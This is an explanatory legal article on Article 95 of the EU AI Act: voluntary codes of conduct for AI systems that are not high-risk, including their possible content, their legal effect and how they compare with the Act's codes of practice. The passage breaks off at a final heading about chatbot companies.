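# Article 95 of the EU AI Act: voluntary codes of conduct for AI systems that are not high-risk

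## What is Article 95, and which AI systems does it concern?

Article 95 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission and the member states to encourage companies and other organisations to write codes of conduct for AI, though writing or joining a code is voluntary. A code can apply some or all of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as risk management and human oversight, to systems that are not high-risk. It can also set goals for AI systems in general, on matters like energy use or inclusive design.

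The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024. It defines an AI system, roughly, as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Its requirements for a system depend mostly on the system's purpose.

### The Act's categories

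The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of the internet for facial images, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the ninth, which concerns systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. This prohibition applies from 2 December 2026.

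High-risk systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties. Article 6 of the Act classifies a system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a product covered by the EU product laws in Annex I, such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. The second is when the system has a use listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses in eight areas, including recruitment, education, credit scoring and policing.

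The Act also sets transparency rules. People must be able to know when they are talking to a chatbot, providers of generative systems must mark the output as artificial, and anyone who publishes a deep fake must disclose that it is one. The Act adds very little for other AI systems. In its published questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission describes most AI systems as free of additional legal obligations. This is nearly right, but Article 4 still requires all providers and deployers to take measures to support AI literacy among their staff.

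The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and serve as the basis of many systems, in a separate chapter. Their providers must document them and respect copyright law, and providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Article 95 applies to systems, so a code under it could cover a customer-service chatbot that runs on a general-purpose model. The Act provides a different instrument, the code of practice, for the model itself.

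A provider is a person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for something other than private purposes. In the European Commission's example, the developer of a CV-screening tool is the provider, and a bank that uses the tool to hire is a deployer. The EU AI Act defines the AI Office as the Commission's function of implementing and supervising the rules on AI, not as a separate agency, so any reference to the AI Office in the Act means the Commission.

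### What is left after classification

The Act does not describe systems "other than high-risk". The class consists of whatever remains once a provider has worked through Article 6, so it is very mixed. It includes spam filters, as well as face unlock on phones, which the European Commission regards as posing no significant risk to fundamental rights. It also includes ordinary customer-service chatbots, even though the transparency rules apply to them, because Article 95 excludes only high-risk systems.

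Other members of the class lie much closer to that line. Article 6(3) allows a provider to treat a system as not high-risk, although its use appears in Annex III, if the system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act names four situations in which this can be so:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
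- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Otherwise, the provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies, but it must document its assessment before the system reaches the market, show it to national authorities on request, and register the system in the EU database. In the Omnibus, the EU kept these duties but shortened the registration entry, which no longer includes a summary of the provider's grounds. The public can therefore look up which exemption a provider relies on, but not why. A code modelled on the high-risk requirements probably makes most sense for these borderline systems, since they operate in the same sensitive fields as high-risk systems and their providers have already had to think about their risks.

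The Omnibus also enlarged the class of systems that are not high-risk by narrowing the term "safety component". Under the old definition, a component counted if it fulfilled a safety function, or if its failure endangered the health and safety of people or property. The definition did not explain "safety function", and the European Union said it made the change because the wording risked covering more systems than the danger justified. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. New paragraphs in Article 6 exclude systems that serve solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control, as long as the purpose is unrelated to safety. They also exclude products that need an outside assessment only for a reason unrelated to safety, such as radio interference.

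It is hard to tell how much this changes. The second half of the old definition remains, and the new Article 6(1b) repeats it, so a component whose failure would endanger health and safety is still a safety component, whatever its purpose. The change therefore benefits functions that can fail without hurting anyone. Software that sends a lift to the busiest floor would now seem to fall outside the high-risk category, while software that detects a person in the lift's doorway remains high-risk.

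The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, which already covered cars and aircraft. The EU will write the AI requirements for these products into their own sectoral laws. Their high-risk AI systems remain high-risk, but only a few of the Act's articles apply to them. Article 95 is not one of those articles, so its paragraph on codes for "all AI systems" does not cover these high-risk systems.

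The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) estimated that no more than 5% to 15% of all AI applications would be high-risk, which would leave at least 85% to Article 95. This was a guess made before the legislators had settled the list of high-risk uses, so it is best read as an order of magnitude.

### Why the Commission chose codes for the rest

Voluntary codes are older than the Act. *The European Union's AI Act*, a scholarly account of the law, describes how EU policy moved from industry self-regulation through non-binding ethics codes towards binding law, partly out of alarm at the use of political microtargeting to manipulate voters. In July 2020, the Commission was still considering options ranging from the status quo to binding criteria for all applications, according to Agence Europe's *Commission publishes initial impact assessment on artificial intelligence* (2020).

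The full impact assessment, which accompanied the April 2021 proposal, compared five options. The European Commission estimated the maximum yearly cost of each by 2025 as follows.

| Option | Content | Compliance and administration | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Voluntary EU label for trustworthy AI | €0 to €3 billion, all voluntary | €0 |
| 2 | Separate rules, sector by sector | no estimate | no estimate |
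| 3 | Binding requirements for high-risk AI only | €100 million to €500 million | about €100 million |
| 3+ | Option 3, with voluntary codes of conduct for other AI | as option 3, and up to €3 billion if all other AI followed equally strict codes | slightly above €100 million |
| 4 | Binding requirements for all AI | about €3 billion | €1 billion to €3 billion |

The Commission reached the €3 billion figure by assuming that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop and that meeting the requirements adds €6,000 to €7,000, excluding the cost of measures a competent firm would take anyway. It put this extra cost at 4% to 5% of the development cost (the actual ratio is slightly lower) and applied that percentage to €65 billion, the highest available forecast of European AI investment in 2025. For option 3, it then took 5% to 15% of the result.

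The Commission concluded that option 4, binding requirements for all AI systems, was disproportionate because it would bring little benefit for the money spent. It argued that most of the additional systems, such as industrial ones, do not depend on public trust, so their makers would bear the cost without gaining customers. It also argued that some products might never appear, and that authorities would have to supervise the whole market instead of a small part of it.

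The cost argument is persuasive against option 4 as the Commission defined it, which applied all the high-risk requirements to every AI system at the same cost per system. It is weaker against a shorter list of binding requirements for lower-risk systems. None of the five options included such a list, apart from the transparency duties.

Adding codes to option 3 was then an easy choice. Firms could use them to show customers that their systems were trustworthy, and the Commission expected trust to be at least as high as under option 3 alone and possibly much higher. It considered the codes cost-effective because a firm would join a voluntary code only if it expected to gain. Codes are therefore unlikely to do firms much harm, but it doesn't follow that many firms will join, and the Commission acknowledged that the number of systems developed under codes was uncertain.

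A voluntary label had more political support at the time. The Council had asked for one in June 2020, as had ministries from 14 member states. In the public consultation, 50.5% of respondents thought a label for non-high-risk AI would be useful or very useful, while 34% disagreed with the approach. The Commission rejected the label because it thought one would be too complex and costly for small firms and too easy to confuse with the CE mark that high-risk systems would carry. It also expected standards for so many kinds of system to be slow to write. Codes of conduct would not need the Commission's approval.

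According to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), industry and public authorities agreed with limiting binding requirements to high-risk applications, while citizens and civil society were more likely to object.

### From Article 69 to Article 95

The European Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 put the provision on codes in Article 69. That article had the same structure as the present Article 95, with one paragraph each on the high-risk requirements, further themes, who may draw up a code, and small firms. Its four example themes were environmental sustainability, accessibility for people with disabilities, stakeholder participation in design, and diversity in development teams. In its impact assessment, the Commission had rejected mandatory requirements on environmental and societal well-being and on gender equality, and had suggested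 that codes could cover diversity, accessibility and the environment instead.

European Sources Online's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2024) gives the later dates. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, adopted its position on 6 December 2022 and changed the list of themes little. The European Parliament voted on 14 June 2023. Its version added AI literacy, the effects of AI on vulnerable people, and gender equality, and it linked the codes to a set of general principles for trustworthy AI that Parliament hoped to put into the Act. The two institutions reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023 and signed the Act on 13 June 2024.

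Article 95 of the final Act covers all four themes from the 2021 proposal and most of Parliament's additions. Parliament's general principles did not become a separate article, but the list of themes begins with the EU's ethical guidelines for trustworthy AI.

The bodies responsible for promoting the codes also changed. Under the 2021 draft, the Commission and the member states were to encourage codes based on the high-risk requirements, and the Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of member-state representatives, were to encourage codes on the other themes. Parliament added the AI Office, meaning a new and independent EU body. In the final text, the AI Office and the member states promote both kinds of code, but this addition changes little because "AI Office" now means the Commission. A more important change is that deployers can now draw up codes themselves.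 The 2021 draft left that to providers and their associations, which could involve users.

The Omnibus amended only the last paragraph of Article 95. The AI Office and the member states already had to consider the needs of small and medium-sized enterprises when promoting codes. They must now also consider the needs of small mid-caps, the next size up.

### When it applies

Article 95 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general date of application in Article 113 of the Act. Under the original timetable, which EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1689* (2024) reproduces, the high-risk requirements were to apply from the same day for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for systems under the product laws in Annex I. However, the European standardisation bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline for the standards that were to explain these requirements in technical detail, and many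 member states were slow to set up their authorities. In the Omnibus, the European Union therefore moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

Article 95 therefore applies sixteen months before the first binding requirements it refers to. An organisation that writes a code today can copy those requirements from the Act, but it cannot yet see how high-risk providers meet them or how authorities enforce them. The postponement also covers nearly all of Article 6, so until December 2027 at the earliest, anyone who wants to know whether a system is "other than high-risk" has to use classification rules that do not yet apply.

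## What can a code of conduct under Article 95 contain?

A code can draw on the Act's high-risk requirements (Article 95(1)), the wider themes in Article 95(2), or both. Paragraphs 3 and 4 cover who writes the code and how the authorities should treat smaller firms. The article sets no minimum number of commitments, so a code can contain just one.

Two of the Act's recitals help to interpret these short paragraphs. Recitals are numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. They create no duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles. SpringLex's *Article 95 Codes of conduct for voluntary application of specific requirements* (2024) prints recital 27, on the EU's ethics guidelines, and recital 165, on codes of conduct, next to the article.

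### Paragraph 1: borrowing the high-risk requirements

Under paragraph 1, the AI Office and the member states must "encourage and facilitate" codes that apply "some or all" of the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 to systems that are not high-risk. According to recital 165, a code should adapt these requirements to the system's purpose and lower risk. The recital gives model cards and data cards as examples of good industry practice. A model card is a short document on what a model is for, how its developers tested it and where it performs badly. A data card does the same for a dataset.

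Section 2 consists of Articles 8 to 15, which EdLaw's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces in their 2026 wording. Article 8 sets out the general duty to comply, which takes account of the system's purpose and the state of the art even for high-risk systems. The other seven articles contain the specific requirements. The Act does not provide lighter versions of these requirements, so the versions in the last column below are only illustrations.

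| Article | What it requires for a high-risk system | What a lighter version might look like |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | A continuous process that identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from misuse, and reduces them to an acceptable level. Providers test the system against metrics they chose beforehand. | A short list of risks, each with a responsible employee, which the provider reviews once a year and before major updates |
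| 10, data governance | Training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers look for harmful biases and correct them. | A data card, and a bias check for the groups most likely to lose out |
| 11, technical documentation | A file that shows authorities how the system complies. It must exist before the system reaches the market, and the provider must keep it up to date. | A model card of two or three pages |
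| 12, record-keeping | Automatic logs throughout the system's life, so that people can trace problems and monitor its operation | Logs of model versions, failures and complaints |
| 13, transparency | Instructions that tell deployers the system's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances in which it could cause harm | One page in plain language on the system's purpose and known weaknesses |
| 14, human oversight | A design that lets people understand the system, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it | An employee with the authority to switch the system off, and a contact for complaints |
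| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Appropriate and consistent performance, accuracy figures in the instructions, and protection against errors, attacks and feedback loops that reinforce bias | One published accuracy figure, which the provider checks at each update, and ordinary IT security |

Some of these requirements are easier to scale down than others. A risk list or a technical file can be shorter. Human oversight is harder to scale down, because Article 14 includes the ability to reverse the system's output in a particular case. No one can do that for every message a spam filter handles, so a code for such a system would have to have people oversee the system as a whole rather than each decision.

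Article 13 poses a different problem because its instructions are for deployers. A company that builds a chatbot for its own website is both provider and deployer, so it would be writing instructions for itself. Its customers might find the information useful, but Article 13 does not cover them. Articles 9 and 12 also refer to post-market monitoring, which the Act requires elsewhere and only for high-risk systems. A code that adopts these articles therefore needs another source of information about how the AI system performs in use, such as user complaints. For these reasons, copying Section 2 word for word would make a poor code.

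Section 2 also leaves out much of what the Act requires of high-risk providers. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page lists further duties, including a quality management system, a conformity assessment before the system reaches the market, and registration in the EU database. Later parts of the Act contain these duties, the CE marking requirement, and the duties of deployers, such as the fundamental rights impact assessment that public bodies must carry out.

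A paragraph 1 code can therefore describe a good system without including any checks for whether a system meets that description. A firm may add a quality management system or an outside audit, although these are not among the requirements that paragraph 1 tells the authorities to promote. It may not add the CE marking, which EU law reserves for products that must carry it. Paragraph 1 does mention "related governance mechanisms", a term the Act does not define. A trade association could rely on this term to set up a committee that reviews members' reports and hears complaints.

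### Paragraph 2: goals for any AI system

Paragraph 2 covers "all AI systems", so it includes high-risk ones, except those in cars, machinery and the other products to which Article 95 does not apply. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025), a paper on how developers can put the Act into practice, reads the article the same way, noting that the Act does not oblige providers of high-risk AI to monitor the environmental impact of development, but that Article 95 lets them do so voluntarily. Recital 165 also mentions AI models, but the article does not, and a recital cannot widen an article.

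Codes under paragraph 2 need "clear objectives and key performance indicators". An objective is what the code is meant to improve, and an indicator is the figure that shows whether it has improved. Paragraph 1 has no such condition, but recital 165 recommends objectives and indicators for voluntary codes in general. Neither the article nor the recital requires a starting value, a deadline or an outside check, and those who draw up the code choose how ambitious the target is.

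The paragraph names five themes as examples, and authors may add others. The first is the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which an independent group of experts wrote for the Commission in 2019. Recital 27 sums up their seven principles:

- human oversight, so that people can control the system;
- robustness, so that it withstands faults and misuse;
- data governance that protects privacy and keeps the quality of data high;
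- transparency towards deployers and the people affected;
- fairness, including equal access and the avoidance of unlawful bias;
- benefit to society and the environment;
- accountability.

These principles are one optional theme among five in Article 95, but under recital 27 they should "in any case serve as a basis" for codes of conduct. Recitals are not binding, so a code that ignores the guidelines would still fit Article 95.

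A code based on Section 2 will cover much of the guidelines anyway, because both include human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency. The guidelines go further on society and the environment. For example, they include the long-term effects of AI on democracy, for which it is hard to imagine an indicator that a single firm could use. Recital 27 explains six of the principles in a sentence each but does not explain accountability, so whoever drafts a code has to decide what it means.

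### Environmental sustainability

The second theme is assessing and reducing the environmental impact of AI systems, including through energy-efficient programming, design, training and use. There is little binding law on this. Providers of general-purpose AI models must document a model's energy consumption, or at least an estimate of it, but the Act does not require this for AI systems.

There is no official method yet for measuring the energy use of AI. According to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German federal network regulator, the relevant European standards are still pending. Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU* reports that the Commission has opened a consultation on how to measure AI's energy use and emissions. For now, those who draw up a code must choose their own measure.

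One candidate comes from the Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026). The foundation proposes its own metric as an indicator for Article 95 codes:

SCI = (E × I + M) / R

Here E is the electricity the software uses, in kilowatt-hours, and I is the carbon emissions per kilowatt-hour on the local grid. M is the software's share of the emissions from making, transporting and disposing of the hardware. R is the unit of work, such as one generated image or one page of scanned text. The result is a rate, for example grams of CO2 equivalent per image.

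The choice between carbon and energy changes what a firm has to do. By the foundation's figures, a training run that uses 1,000 megawatt-hours causes about 20 tonnes of emissions in Sweden, 350 in Germany and 700 in Poland. A firm could therefore meet a carbon target, but not an energy target, by moving its computing from Poland to Sweden without making the system more efficient. The foundation acknowledges that energy is simpler to measure and verify, that hardware makers rarely publish the data needed for M, and that no one has to check the scores independently. Although it has an interest in the success of its metric, it rates the fit with Article 95 as only partial.

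A code's drafters must also decide which activities to count. An overview of measurement methods by France's Direction générale des Entreprises includes a specification from the French standards body AFNOR that covers the full life cycle of an AI model, from raw materials onwards. It also includes a Google method that covers only inference, the computing a finished model does to answer requests. Two firms with identical systems could report very different figures if one used the AFNOR specification and the other used Google's method.

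The Bundesnetzagentur refers readers to guides such as the Green AI Guidelines for practical advice on efficient software and the choice of hardware and data centres. A code of conduct could include such advice as commitments.

### AI literacy

The third theme, AI literacy, overlaps most directly with a binding duty. Article 4 originally required all providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. In the Omnibus, the European Union softened this to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and added that firms need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. One reason it gave was the burden on smaller firms.

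The Commission had proposed going further, by dropping the binding duty and only encouraging firms to act. In slides for the member states (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII*, 2026), it argued that the right measures vary too much with a firm's size, sector and risks for a general rule to be specific. The legislators kept a duty, but the argument also matters for codes, because a code for one sector or one type of system could include specific measures that a general law cannot.

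A promise to train staff now adds almost nothing to Article 4. A code goes further if it sets a level of knowledge and tests for it, which the amended article does not require. It could also cover people outside the firm. Article 4 covers only staff and others who operate or use AI on the firm's behalf, while the Act's definition of AI literacy includes people affected by a system. For example, a bank could commit to explaining to customers how its chatbot works and when to ask for a human adviser.

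### Inclusive design and vulnerable persons

The fourth theme is how firms develop a system. Article 95 mentions diverse development teams and stakeholder participation, and recital 165 names trade unions, consumer organisations and researchers among those who could take part. A team's composition is easy to measure, but the figure does not show whether the team designed the system any differently. An indicator of what the firm changed after consulting stakeholders would be more informative, but would take more work to compile.

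The fifth theme covers harm to vulnerable people, accessibility for people with disabilities, and gender equality. Here too, some commitments would only repeat the law. For example, EU accessibility rules have required most online shops and consumer banks to make their services accessible since June 2025, with an exception for very small firms.

To test a system for bias against a group, a firm usually needs to know who belongs to the group. That can be a legal problem, because EU data protection law generally prohibits the processing of sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or religion. The AI Act originally contained an exception for bias correction only for providers of high-risk systems. The new Article 4a(2), which the European Union added in the Omnibus, extends it to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The processing must be strictly necessary, and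 the suspected bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The firm must also meet all of these conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough;
- the firm restricts re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation;
- it strictly controls and documents access;
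- no other party receives the data or gains access to them;
- it deletes them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends;
- its records explain why it needed them.

Article 4a(2) gives a permission and expressly does not oblige anyone to look for bias. A code could turn the permission into a commitment, but only for systems with serious effects. The legislators give the example of a tool that scores applicants for public permits or licences. A system that recommends films would probably not qualify. The ban on access by others seems to prevent an outside auditor from seeing the sensitive data, so the auditor would have to work from the results. Gender bias is easier to check because a person's sex does not count as sensitive data here, although the ordinary data protection rules still apply.

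### Who writes the code, and for which systems

Paragraph 3 allows individual providers or deployers, or organisations that represent them, to draw up a code, so a single company can write one for itself. Civil society organisations and academics may be involved, but the article does not provide for codes that they write alone. Recital 165 recommends including them "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to the firms. Their involvement would matter most in the choice of indicators, since a firm that chooses its own has a reason to prefer ones it can easily meet.

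A code may cover one system or several, taking into account how similar their purposes are. An association of retailers could write a code for product recommenders, and its members could then compare results using the same indicators. A code for everything a large software company sells would have to be much vaguer.

Paragraph 4, in its 2026 wording, requires the AI Office and the member states to consider "the specific interests and needs of SMEs, including start-ups, and SMCs" when they promote codes. SMEs have fewer than 250 employees and SMCs fewer than 750, and both must also stay below certain financial limits. This duty does not entitle a small firm to lighter commitments, though a code can provide for them. Drafters may be able to borrow from Article 11, under which the Commission must create a simplified documentation form for SMEs and SMCs with high-risk systems.

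### An invented example: a product recommender

Suppose an online retailer has developed a system that recommends products in its own shop. The system is not high-risk, and the retailer writes a code with one commitment and one indicator for each theme in paragraph 2. The retailer and its figures are invented.

| Theme | Commitment | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics guidelines (transparency) | Tell shoppers why they see a product | Share of recommendations that come with a reason rises from 0% to 95% |
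| Environmental sustainability | Use less electricity for recommendations | Consumption per 1,000 recommendations falls from 2.0 to 1.5 watt-hours |
| AI literacy | Teach the staff who run the system to recognise its errors | 90% of them pass a practical test each year |
| Inclusive design | Consult a panel of shoppers, including older and disabled people, before each redesign | The retailer acts on, or publicly answers, all of the panel's objections |
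| Vulnerable persons, accessibility and gender equality | Stop steering women towards dearer versions of the same product | Average price gap between the razors it recommends to women and to men falls from 8% to 2% |

The energy commitment saves little electricity, although it promises a 25% cut and has a clear starting value and target. The shop makes 20 million recommendations a month, so the system's monthly consumption falls from 40 to 30 kilowatt-hours. That saving is worth two or three euros, and measuring it probably costs the retailer more. On the German grid, it avoids about 3.5 kilograms of CO2 a month, according to the Green Software Foundation's figures.

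Because the indicator is a rate, the retailer could meet it while using more electricity in total if the shop made more than about 27 million recommendations a month. The indicator also omits training, which may well use more electricity than the recommendations do if the retailer retrains the model every night. It would have been better to measure the whole system first and then choose a target for the part that uses the most.

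The other indicators have weaknesses too. The retailer could reach 95% on transparency by telling every shopper "you may like this", and it could make the staff test easy. The price gap is the most convincing of the five because it measures an effect on shoppers, but the retailer could close it by recommending more expensive razors to men.

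## What legal effect does a code have, and how does it differ from the Act's codes of practice?

A code of conduct has almost no legal effect under the AI Act. A company gains no legal advantage by joining one and does not infringe the Act by breaking it, but it may infringe consumer law if it has advertised the code. The Act's codes of practice have somewhat more legal effect because they concern duties that companies have with or without a code.

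### Whom Article 95 binds

The EU AI Act's duty to promote codes of conduct binds only the AI Office and the member states. It has no deadline or target, so a breach would be very hard to prove. A member state that published a template and held a workshop would probably fulfil it. Companies "may" draw up codes, but face no consequences if they don't.

Article 95 contains no approval procedure. Companies do not have to notify anyone of a code, there is no public register, and no official body monitors whether members keep their promises. The only official check is a general review under Article 112 of the Act, which requires the Commission to evaluate the impact and effectiveness of codes for systems that are not high-risk by 2 August 2028 and every three years after that. Member states and national authorities must give the Commission information on request, but companies have no such duty.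 Without a register, the Commission will first have to find out which codes exist.

A code of conduct also gives no presumption of conformity, the rule that whoever follows a given standard is taken to meet the requirement it covers unless someone shows otherwise. Providers of high-risk systems can obtain this presumption by following harmonised European standards. The high-risk requirements do not bind other systems, so there is no conformity to presume. If a provider later gave its system a high-risk purpose, the technical file it had written under a code might save it some work, but authorities would not have to accept the file as proof of conformity.

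The Act also sets no fine for breaking one of these codes. Article 99, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, lists the provisions whose breach can lead to a fine, and Article 95 is not among them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the AI Office a wider power over the systems it supervises itself. The office can fine companies for infringing "any applicable provision" of the Act, including provisions that Article 99 does not list. This power still does not cover breaches of a code, because Article 95 places no obligation on companies.

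A measure from a code could become binding under the Act in one way. If the AI Office investigates a company for a suspected infringement, the company can offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding under the new Article 75b. The company might well offer something it had already promised in a code of conduct. If it then broke the binding commitment, it would risk a fine and daily penalty payments. However, the obligation would come from the AI Office's decision rather than the code, and the commitment would have to address a duty that the Act already imposes.

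A published code can also affect how the Act classifies a system. The Act's definition of a system's intended purpose takes account of the provider's "promotional or sales materials and statements" (Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If a bank's code for its chatbot promises fair loan decisions, that promise would be evidence that the chatbot is meant for credit scoring, a high-risk use.

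### How a promise can still bind a company

Article 2(9) of the Act leaves other EU rules on consumer protection unaffected. The most relevant are in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005/29/EC), which prohibits businesses from misleading consumers. It defines a code of conduct as an agreement or set of rules, not imposed by law, that traders undertake to be bound by in a particular practice or sector. A trade association's code under Article 95 could easily fit this definition. A code that one company writes for itself fits less clearly, although under the directive a single trader can be responsible for a code.

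Under Article 6(2)(b) of the directive, a company that breaks a code misleads consumers if all of these conditions hold:

- it has undertaken to be bound by the code;
- the commitment is firm and verifiable, and not just an aspiration;
- it indicates in its marketing or other dealings with consumers that the code binds it;
- the practice is likely to make the average consumer take a decision, such as a purchase, that they would not otherwise have taken.

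The invented online retailer promised reasons for 95% of its recommendations. If it advertises the code and gives reasons for only 40%, it has broken a firm and verifiable commitment, though it would be harder to show that the promise affected what shoppers bought. A retailer that had promised to "strive for transparent AI" would run little risk. The objectives and indicators that Article 95(2) requires therefore make a code easier to enforce under consumer law. This gives a cautious company a reason to choose soft targets or to keep the code out of its advertising.

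Annex I of the directive lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so an authority need not show any effect on consumers. Point 1 prohibits a company from falsely claiming to have signed a code, and point 3 prohibits it from falsely claiming that a public or other body has endorsed one. Because the AI Act has no approval procedure for codes of conduct, a slogan like "our EU-approved AI code" would almost certainly be false. A ministry could still endorse a code, and companies could then truthfully say so.

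Directive (EU) 2024/825, which member states were to apply from 27 September 2026, added a stricter rule for claims about future environmental performance. A company that makes such a claim needs a detailed public plan with measurable targets and deadlines, and an independent expert must check its progress regularly. A retailer that advertised a future cut in its AI system's energy use would therefore probably need the independent check that Article 95 leaves optional.

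Consumer authorities and courts enforce these rules, not the authorities responsible for AI. The directive protects only consumers, so it would not help a warehouse operator whose software supplier had broken a code. Business customers can instead write a code's commitments into their contracts, so that a supplier that broke the code would also be in breach of contract. MLGTS's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a law firm's briefing, advises companies to use contracts in the same way to pass on the Act's binding requirements for AI-generated content to their suppliers. Trade unions have a similar option, since Article 2(11) of the Act leaves room for collective agreements that protect workers better than the Act does.

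### The code of practice for general-purpose AI models

Codes of practice are voluntary too, but they explain how to meet obligations that apply whether or not a company signs. *Article 56*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, provides for codes on general-purpose AI models. The AI Office may invite model providers and national authorities to help draw up a code, and civil society, academics and other companies may support the work. The AI Office must also aim to have participants report regularly on what they have done, a provision with no counterpart in Article 95.

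The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, after independent experts had drafted it in several rounds of consultation. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern duties that Article 53 imposes on providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, concerns the additional duties in Article 55 for models with systemic risk. The Commission has allowed companies to sign chapters separately. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

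The Commission assessed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as adequate on 1 August 2025. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, the Commission noted that the code had no formal key performance indicators but considered its reporting commitments sufficient for the time being. Article 95(2) is stricter on paper because it requires such indicators for codes of conduct. However, nobody has the task of checking them, whereas the AI Office follows up the General-Purpose AI Code.

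Signing a code of practice can also affect a fine. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. When setting the amount, the Commission must take into account the commitments the provider has made in a code of practice, but the article does not specify how much difference they should make.

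### The code of practice for AI-generated content

Article 50(7) provides for codes on marking and labelling AI-generated content. The European Commission published the first on 10 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The press sometimes calls it a "code of conduct". A headline on the Italian news site Punto Informatico, for example, used "codice di condotta", the Italian term for a code under Article 95.

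Six independent experts led the drafting of the code, and more than 187 participants from industry, civil society, academia and elsewhere took part, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Section 1 covers providers' marking duty, and section 2 covers deployers' labelling duty, which applies to deepfakes and certain AI-generated texts on matters of public interest. A company can sign either section or both, but cannot choose individual commitments within a section.

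The commitments are much more specific than the wording of the Act. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) explains that providers must generally combine digitally signed metadata with an invisible watermark, because no single technique yet meets all the Act's criteria. They must also offer detection tools, usually free of charge. Deployers must place a clear label where people first encounter the content, and can use a standard EU icon as the label.

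The Commission found the code adequate on 8 July 2026, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board did so the next day. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance in all member states, but MLGTS stresses that a signature is not conclusive evidence. Authorities can still investigate whether a signatory marks its content. A company may decline to sign, but it has the same legal duties and must show that its own methods are adequate. Faegre Drinker expects authorities to send such companies more requests for information and to ask for detailed comparisons with the code. By contrast, a company that adopts no code under Article 95 does not have to explain its choice to anyone.

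### What the Omnibus changed

Before the Omnibus, the AI Office and the Board both assessed whether a code of practice was adequate. The Commission could then approve the code and give it "general validity within the Union" through an implementing act, a binding measure on which it must involve a committee of member-state representatives. The Act did not explain this phrase, which might have meant that companies had to follow the code even if they had not signed it.

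The European Union removed this power of approval for both kinds of code. The Commission now assesses a code itself, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and the Board no longer makes its own assessment. According to Recital 41 of the Omnibus, formal approval is not strictly necessary because the codes have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity. The recital adds that model providers should still be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The new procedure took effect on 27 July 2026, after both existing codes had been assessed.

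If the Commission finds a code of practice inadequate, it can adopt binding common rules on how to carry out the duties the code covers. Companies therefore have a reason to help write a workable code, because the Commission may otherwise write the rules without them. Article 95 does not give the Commission this power for codes of conduct.

The three instruments compare as follows.

| | Codes of conduct | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Code of practice on AI-generated content |
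|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 95 | Article 56 | Article 50(7) |
| Purpose | To encourage good practice that the Act does not require | To help model providers meet their duties | To help companies mark and label AI-generated content |
| Drafters | Companies or their associations, with other groups if they wish | Independent experts, in a process run by the AI Office | Independent experts, in a process run by the AI Office |
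| Addressees | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Providers and deployers of generative AI systems |
| Underlying duty | Usually none | Articles 53 and 55 | Article 50(2), (4) and (5) |
| Official assessment | None for individual codes | Adequate (1 August 2025) | Adequate (8 and 9 July 2026) |
| Effect of adherence | None under the Act, but consumer law may apply to companies that advertise a code | Helps to show compliance, without proving it, and counts when the Commission sets a fine | Helps to show compliance, without proving it |

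### Which code concerns a company with a chatbot?

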